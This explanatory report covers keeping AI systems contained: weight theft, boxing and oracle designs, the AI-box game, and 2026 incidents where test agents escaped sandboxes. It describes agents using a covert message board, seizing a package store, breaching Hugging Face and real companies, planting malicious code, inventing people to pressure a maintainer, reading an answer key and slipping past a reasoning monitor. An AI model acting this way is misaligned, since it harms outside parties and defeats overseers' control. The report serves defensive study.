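
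Google DeepMind's paper adds that an imitator might not acquire a model's dangerous abilities if the model refuses to demonstrate them. But Anthropic expects that stealing the weights will become more attractive as it becomes harder to learn from a model's answers.

Other signals expose the customers. *Whisper Leak* inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models from the size and timing of data packets. For many of the models, its classifier could pick out a sensitive topic such as money laundering without any false alarms, although it then caught only 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations. Adding random padding, sending words in larger groups and inserting dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

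RAND's SL5 requires a model to take the same amount of time for every answer. Like the fixed waits in the seL4 project, this makes the system as slow as its slowest case.

### Leaks that became public

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The first was in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone put them online within days. The second was a leak from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive confirmed in early 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies where a file came from.

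Neither leak required a break-in, because both developers had given the file to people outside the company. An egress limit on their own servers would not have helped. Brown and colleagues recommend watermarks because they are cheap and survive a reasonable amount of tampering. A watermark may deter a customer who fears a lawsuit, but it cannot retrieve the weights once they have leaked.

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had left a database of chat logs and secret keys open to the internet, apparently by mistake. That November, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, had taken the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI reported a loss of weights.

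In Anthropic's best-documented case, in April 2026, contractors at its data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and said that nobody had reached the weights or customer data. The contractors had permission to use the platform but not those models, so the incident combined insider misconduct with a design mistake.

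Anthropic also found that, from May 2025 to April 2026, one setting had turned off both the filters that block dangerous biological content in its suppliers' traffic and the log of what those filters would have flagged. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. When the company later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. Nobody stole weights this way, but a single fault that disabled both blocking and logging in an egress monitor could let a thief take them without the theft being logged.

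As with juries, the list of known cases is probably incomplete. A government that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

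## Proposals to keep an AI system in a box

Some researchers have proposed protecting the outside world from a very capable AI system by running it on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only by answering its operators' questions. Researchers call this boxing, and a system that only answers questions an oracle. These restrictions are much stricter than the limits on outgoing data meant to keep thieves from copying a model.

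Sequestration mainly protects jurors from outside influence, and everybody wants the verdict to come out, whereas a box is mainly meant to protect outsiders from what is inside. The system may also work against the seal, as a bribed juror might, so the box's designers need to close covert channels as well as side channels. Keeping information out of the box achieves less, because a model that has trained on much of the internet is like a juror who read about the case before the trial.

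In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than humans so that people could safely study and use what they produced. The idea resembles Lampson's earlier work on confining ordinary programs. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had raised the idea of making advanced AI leakproof. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure, but said only that it "might delay" harm. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle, a system that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote guidelines for containment software, building on their 2016 paper about testing systems with unknown motives and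 abilities. They wanted the software to withstand information leaks, cyberattacks from inside and attempts to manipulate the staff.

### The AI-box exercise

In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the claim that a person who had decided to keep an AI system in its box could simply keep refusing to release it. In each of two tests, he played the AI in a private text chat with a volunteer, who played a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first test, in March, and $20 in the second, in July.

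After those two tests, Yudkowsky published rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release obtained by a trick does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking and may not consult anyone else. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome.

According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), Yudkowsky eventually played five times and talked his way out in three. Justin Corwin ran 26 trials with similar results. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* notes that Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him.

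Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games are too few to estimate how often people give in. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine giving in. Since the conversations are secret, nobody else can check why the gatekeepers changed their minds.

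The stakes were also unrealistic, because a gatekeeper who gave in released nothing dangerous. This probably made giving in easier than it would be in a laboratory. But the AI player was a human, and the proposal is meant to contain systems that may be much more persuasive.

The exercise is still reasonable evidence that some people who feel certain they would refuse can change their minds within hours. It is much weaker evidence about an enclosure that no single person can open. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but said he did not have the time. If each of three gatekeepers independently had a 60% chance of giving in, the chance that all three would give in would be 0.6³, or about 22%. Their decisions would probably not be independent, because an argument that persuaded one might persuade the others, and in the worst case the committee would be no safer than one person.

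### What an answer can carry

Even if an AI system can't break out of its box and its gatekeepers never release it, it can still affect the world through its answers, because people will read them and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from this problem. Lampson's confined program had a similar outlet, since it could hide data in the bill.

One proposal is to let a boxed system answer only yes or no. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) credits this idea to Yampolskiy. A choice among N permitted answers carries at most log₂(N) bits, so ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, enough for 1,024 different messages. The count has to include everything the operators can observe. If the system may also decline to answer, the limit for one question rises from 1 bit to about 1.6. If it can choose which second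 of a minute to reply in, the timing can carry another 5.9 bits. Operators could prevent this by displaying every answer at a fixed time.

| Permitted output | Most bits | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | Checking whether a design has a known flaw |
| One of 32 listed options | 5 | Choosing a research project to fund |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | Picking one of 1,024 candidate drugs |
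| 3,000 characters of text | 24,000 | Explaining a new design or proof |

Narrower outputs are easier to check, because staff can think through the consequences of 32 possible answers but not of every possible page of text. They are also less useful, because a system that chooses from a list cannot suggest an option that nobody thought of. Asking more questions recovers some of the usefulness but also lets the system output more bits.

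Limiting the number of bits a boxed system can output limits how many outcomes it can choose between, but not how bad any of them might be. A one-bit verdict can send someone to prison for life. If a laboratory asks its boxed system whether another model is safe to release, a false "yes" could do more damage than a thousand pages of poetry. The harm depends on the question and on what the readers are prepared to do with the answer.

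Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers have judged safe. If the designers cannot examine each answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

Safe answers can become unsafe when people combine them. Suppose the designers are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is one of 32 messages they have judged safe, but readers see the combined message, which is one of 1,024 that nobody has judged. If both oracles would gain from escaping, each could supply half of a harmful message.

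Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if the operators can check the first half, reward the first system and shut it down before asking for the second half. A single system that answers many questions poses the same problem, so its reward must depend only on its next answer. Many useful questions don't divide into parts that people can check separately.

A short answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the share most likely to rise, investors may buy that share and raise its price. The oracle's reward would then encourage it to pick the share whose price its answer could raise the most.

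### Taking away the reward for escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers but tries to remove any reason to manipulate the reader. The operators ask for a prediction, such as a company's profit in three months' time. In most cases the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the operators read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic scorer then waits for the company to report its profit and rewards the system for accuracy:

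reward = I × S(F, o), with S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Here o is the prediction, F is the actual profit, and I is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 if people read it. Because the error is squared, the system scores best by honestly reporting the average profit it expects. If it considers profits of 4 and 10 equally likely, predicting 7 gives an expected score of −9, while predicting 10 gives −18. An answer that manipulates its readers earns no extra reward, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer.

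Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scoring rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When a prediction was published, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. It had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, as the design intends. The experiment didn't test safety, since the network had no readers to manipulate and no way to escape.

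This design works only for questions that a machine can score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must be willing to test the treatment whenever the machine hides the answer. They also lose the hidden answers, and they must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best prediction would then describe a world in which people had read the second one's answer, and the two oracles' answers could again influence events. Hiding answers less often loses fewer of them but slows learning. If the machine hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred.

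The scorer also has to be impossible to manipulate, because it still receives the hidden answer. Text that exploited a bug in the scoring software could earn a high reward without any human reading it.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a door instead of a random draw. Its Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. "Myopic" means that BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards, so it would gain nothing by persuading the operator to open the door.

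The system learns partly from a second person, a mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to hand over to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the chance of a handover falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, whatever the task.

That proof assumes that the system initially gives a nonzero probability to the true description of its world. One way to guarantee this is to have the system consider every computable world, which no real computer could do. Cohen and colleagues describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable" and offer it as a model for practical designs.

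The safety argument has a gap early in training, because a system that misunderstands its situation might act as if events outside the room affected its reward. Cohen and colleagues add an assumption about which descriptions of the world the system favours, and conclude that it is probably safe in the long run. An operator would have to decide when the system had trained long enough for that conclusion to apply.

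Both designs need a physically secure box. A system that could get out through a network during an episode might seize control of its own rewards, and the incentive argument would then fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect boxing, and Cohen and colleagues require a room that no information can leave while the door is shut. Some of the environments in which developers tested AI in 2026 were far less secure than that. Changing the incentives can therefore supplement a secure box but can't replace it.

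The designs also assume that the system chooses its answers to maximise the reward its designers defined. BoMAI does this because its algorithm is written that way. Developers of language models use rewards to adjust a network's behaviour during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished model will pursue only that reward. Neither design prevents unintentional mistakes, so an operator could still leave the room with a flawed plan.

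### Is containment incomputable?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no design can fully contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds. Their argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. They use this to show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether running it will harm people:

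1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program whatsoever, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

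The proof is valid, but it uses an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, which amounts to a perfect filter. Blocking every connection requires no prediction, and the designers of a low-bandwidth oracle have to judge a short list of answers, not every possible program. The proof itself depends on a working box. In step 2, running T must be harmless in itself, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, "is isolated from the external world".

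The theorem also covers all programs at once. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to understand only the particular program they will run. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, the seL4 team proved that one kernel has no storage channels, although no algorithm could settle that question for every possible kernel. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but accepts that complex systems may remain unpredictable in practice.

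Time limits make the theorem even less relevant. No general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop, but running a program for an hour shows whether it stops within that hour. A laboratory that cuts the power after an hour needs to know only what the system can do in that time. That may still be very hard to predict, but for reasons other than the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede some of this. In the abstract of their 2016 draft, they called containment impossible in principle, but in the published version they wrote "total containment". They also wrote there that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. Those errors need not be dangerous. A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless would never approve a harmful one, assuming its proofs and its definition of harm are sound. It would also block many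 harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones.

They compare the problem to finding "busy beavers", the simple programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them at every size. The case of programs with five internal states was still open in 2021, but an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This supports the critics' point that an unsolvable general problem can have solvable cases, although the six-state case is far harder and a modern AI system is vastly more complicated than a program of either size.

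In the published paper, Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipate the suggestion that designers should stick to programs simple enough to verify. They reply that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but their reply concerns how useful a tightly boxed system would be and doesn't show that the box would leak.

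Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox objects that containment depends partly on how a program computes. Two programs can give identical answers even though one briefly writes a secret to memory, where anyone watching the memory could read it before the program erases it. Rice's theorem does not apply to such differences, so Fox considers it an open question whether some algorithm could recognise every contained machine. The objection does not affect the main proof, which relies directly on the halting problem.

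Fox nevertheless suspects that no such algorithm exists, and cites the AI-box exercise as one reason. The exercise is weak evidence for this, because a gatekeeper who gives in shows only that people are fallible. The example of the erased secret is more useful to someone building a box, because it shows that operators could read every answer, find nothing wrong, and still miss a leak through the computer's memory.

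## AI test environments that were not closed

The sandboxes that AI developers used in 2026 were built for everyday testing, not for holding a superintelligence. They were isolated virtual computers, meant to let a model write and run programs without affecting anything outside. Between January and July 2026, models in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. The OpenAI models had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, but the others did not.

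All three organisations were measuring how well models can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Released models come with filters that block this kind of work, so testers turn the filters off to find out what the model can do. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs before release. During these tests, the model is therefore told to attack while it has unusually few restraints, and the sandbox has to make that safe.

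A sandbox with no connections would be hard to use. Programmers constantly install other people's software, and a realistic test has to let a model do the same. OpenAI let its sandboxes reach a package store, an internal server that keeps copies of public software, because this seemed safer than letting each sandbox contact the internet. But the store had its own internet connection for fetching packages. It also served many sandboxes, and any shared resource can carry signals between its users. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program could have used the store only if the store was also confined or could be trusted, and it turned out to be neither.

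### How OpenAI found out

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test passed messages to one another and reached the internet through shared infrastructure, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent (a copy of a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board. The team also noticed agents accessing the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were leaving messages in the package store. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

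On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of it, investigators took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered.

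OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in itself. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the combined alerts revealed an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety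 filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The investigators then ran an openly available model on their own machines.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity involving the package store's credentials, but at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

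OpenAI found those credentials itself, so it would probably have discovered the break-in eventually even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run it on these tests. The need for realistic results does little to justify this. Measuring a model's ability requires turning off the filters that block its actions, but monitoring can stay on because it doesn't interfere. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI was testing the monitoring on an incident it already knew about. An alert also helps only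 if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run in June.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking test, cut its research sandboxes off from the package store, and locked away the weights of the unreleased model that had caused most of the damage. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of that model. It also suspended some training of newer models; the suspension lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, was still on hold in late August.

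The longer-term changes separate the safeguards from one another. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one faulty service should no longer open a route to the internet. It is also adding decoys and automatic probes to test its controls. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, its written reasoning must now be monitored.

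Another new rule most directly addresses what went wrong in June. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, roughly ten a minute.

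The outside account differs from OpenAI's on the motive. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test, and its technical report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but after reading the published paper about the test, they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

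They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so agents could have passed by submitting what they had. OpenAI's blog post describes the same mistake, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The difference still matters for test design, because guarding the answers more closely would not have removed this motive. The paper was also an inward leak because, like a juror's private research, it changed how the agents approached a task they were supposed to do without outside help.

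Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents also had enough computing time to keep trying for days.

The outside investigation had a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal starting date, but say they focused mostly on that week. They did not examine the training runs in May or OpenAI's own response, so they can't explain why staff who saw the early signs let the tests continue.

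The volume of material was another problem. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the text. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

Some critics thought OpenAI had learned too little. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its report contains almost none of the models' reasoning. The second complaint is fair to make of the technical report, but the blog post quotes a good deal of that reasoning. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is also training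 models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

### The connection nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest dating from April.

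In every case, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Irregular, a contractor, had built the test environments, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew that the connection was open. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular as saying that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments. Irregular also promised a white paper.

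In the most serious incident, a contractor gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

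Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had also checked only a sample of most test transcripts, so without the review these breaches might never have come to light.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure counts the attacks Anthropic found, not the environments that were open to the internet, and it was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the first search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

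In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September it thought this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

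Experiments supported the revision. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model continued to take offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran the research model that had stopped on its own. In July, Anthropic had called that stop grounds for cautious optimism, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

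A test by Anthropic also complicates OpenAI's plan to rely on written reasoning. A new monitor that reads such reasoning was run on the old transcripts and failed to flag the malicious upload by Mythos 5. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended, whatever the models believed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has since moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

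Anthropic has also asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape first, under close supervision. It asked them to check that each task can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than factual claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the factual claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the test, while the instruction still applies.

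### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar-looking case in which isolation did not fail. AISI, a British government body, had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The sandbox kept them out of AISI's own systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it.

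AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

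Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. At least one violation occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and one of the 35 Sol runs. The nine runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the open internet that later agents found and used. Agents had shared messages through OpenAI's package store in a similar way.

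The first known violation occurred on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. A monitor designed to watch the test as it ran might have caught the agents sooner, but AISI did not have one.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its testers will now have to justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Like Anthropic, it will also check that tasks can be solved as intended. In some of its runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

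### Covert channels and open doors

| Case | What let the agents out | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in a shared package store | 54 days from first internet access to the alert that ended the tests |
| Anthropic | An internet connection that nobody had checked | About three months for the April runs, seven for the January one |
| AISI | Internet access granted on purpose | Three days |

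OpenAI calls some of the improvised exchanges between its agents side channels, but "covert channel" is more accurate because the agents meant to communicate. One agent that found the message board called it "a covert mailbox". The board was crude compared with the timing tricks that worried Lampson and Lipner. In May the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to leave messages, because the access OpenAI had given them for installing software was enough. An overly broad permission therefore contributed to this case as well as to AISI's.

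The agents got from the store to the internet through a connection with defective access controls. Anthropic's contractor had unknowingly left a connection open, and AISI had deliberately opened one. None of the three organisations lost control because an outsider measured heat, processor timing or radio emissions.

The signs that exposed the agents fit the term "side channel" better, and they helped the people guarding the systems. OpenAI's agents crashed the package store on 4 July, unintentionally revealing how heavily they were using it, and AISI first noticed its problem in the pattern of outgoing traffic.

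Anthropic's failure would have been the easiest to prevent. Somebody could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each test. AISI could have allowed downloads only from a short list of sites, though this would have made its test somewhat less realistic. OpenAI's failure was harder to prevent because the company had tested its sandbox, and the agents got through using previously unknown flaws. A package store loaded in advance, with no internet connection and no way for agents to write to it, would probably have removed both the message board and the way out. Agents would then have had only the packages that staff had thought to include.

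In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, a common cause exposed many runs at once. Tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents shared one package store, and one contractor had built the environments for all four Anthropic incidents. Thousands of uneventful runs in the same environment were therefore not independent checks that it was closed.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the agents of leading AI companies, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users did not want. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week METR investigation, which the two can extend, and AISI was arranging a review of its own case. METR also runs tests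 of this kind, and at the end of August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside, though Anthropic's first scan had missed an incident.

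## How to test whether an AI system is isolated

The operators of a sandbox can find many of its faults themselves before they put an AI system inside. They begin by listing every connection and shared resource: networks, storage, package stores, logs, the link to the machines that run the model, and the processor if other programs use it. They also need to know what each of these connects to. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, so a list that stopped at the package store would have made them look isolated.

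The next step is to try each path from inside the sandbox, with the same permissions the AI system will have. A tester might try to contact an outside server that the testers own and see whether anything arrives. The tester should then open the connection on purpose and repeat the attempt, because a mistake in the test can look like a closed connection. If a message gets out when the connection is meant to be closed, there is a hole, but if none does, the tester has learned only that this path was closed to this method at that moment.

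### Why a written description is not enough

In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts described the models' machines as offline because the company thought its contractor had built them that way, but the machines were online. Anthropic later said that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

An accurate description of a sandbox can also mislead. In 2026 the testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 in a sandbox that blocked most of the web. An allowlist, which names the only addresses a machine may contact, let the sandbox fetch software packages, but it also allowed access to GitHub, where programmers publish code. According to ComplexDiscovery, the model downloaded the test's own files from GitHub and read the answer key. Because of this inward leak, the test no longer measured the model's skill. The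 allowlist served its stated purpose, and a tester would have had to try fetching the answers to find out what else it allowed.

Settings also change, so a single check goes out of date. Anthropic wants a sandbox to have no outside connection except to the model, with the access keys for that connection stored elsewhere. When the company searched its recent internal tests, it found that models had used various faulty sandbox settings. None had led to a break-in outside the sandbox, but the operators had evidently not noticed the faults at the time.

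### Planted signals

After closing a path, testers can check whether anyone would notice if it opened again by sending a harmless, marked message out of the sandbox without warning the staff on duty. They record whether a barrier stopped the message, whether a monitor raised an alert, and how long a person took to end the run. If the barrier works, the message may never reach the monitors behind it, so the testers have to open the barrier to test those monitors, preferably inside a second sandbox.

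The exercise has to include the staff. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, but the people on call let the test continue.

The signals should vary in size, because a monitor that detects a gigabyte leaving may miss a password. Some should also come with a misleading explanation, like the written reasoning that led Anthropic's monitor to miss the malicious upload by Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested filters that its coding product uses to detect dangerous actions, and found that they would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Old incidents are useful test cases, but engineers already know what happened in them, so a signal that the monitor's designers have never seen is a harder test.

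### Asking a model to break out

Direct checks cover only the paths that someone has thought of. To look for others, testers can ask a capable model to escape. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of 18 such tests. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes it as a sandbox within a sandbox.

The inner sandbox is a container, which keeps programs apart but lets them share the host computer's kernel. The outer one is a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it is harder to break out of. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, explain how each test works:

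1. The designers give the container, or the software around it, a known fault.
2. They put a short piece of text in the virtual machine, outside the container.
3. They tell the model that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which fault they chose.
4. If the model submits the right text, it has escaped from the container, but it is still inside a virtual machine with no known faults.

This design protects the computer that runs the test. But the containers could reach the internet, which looks riskier after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to run escape attempts offline and to instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out.

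Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 scenarios. Operators should therefore assume that a container with a known fault will not hold a leading model that tries to get out. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that containers alone are generally too weak, and that operators should at minimum run them inside a virtual machine.

The benchmark doesn't estimate the risk of escape from a well-maintained environment. Roughly:

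chance of escape = (chance of a known fault × chance that the model exploits it) + chance of escape by another route

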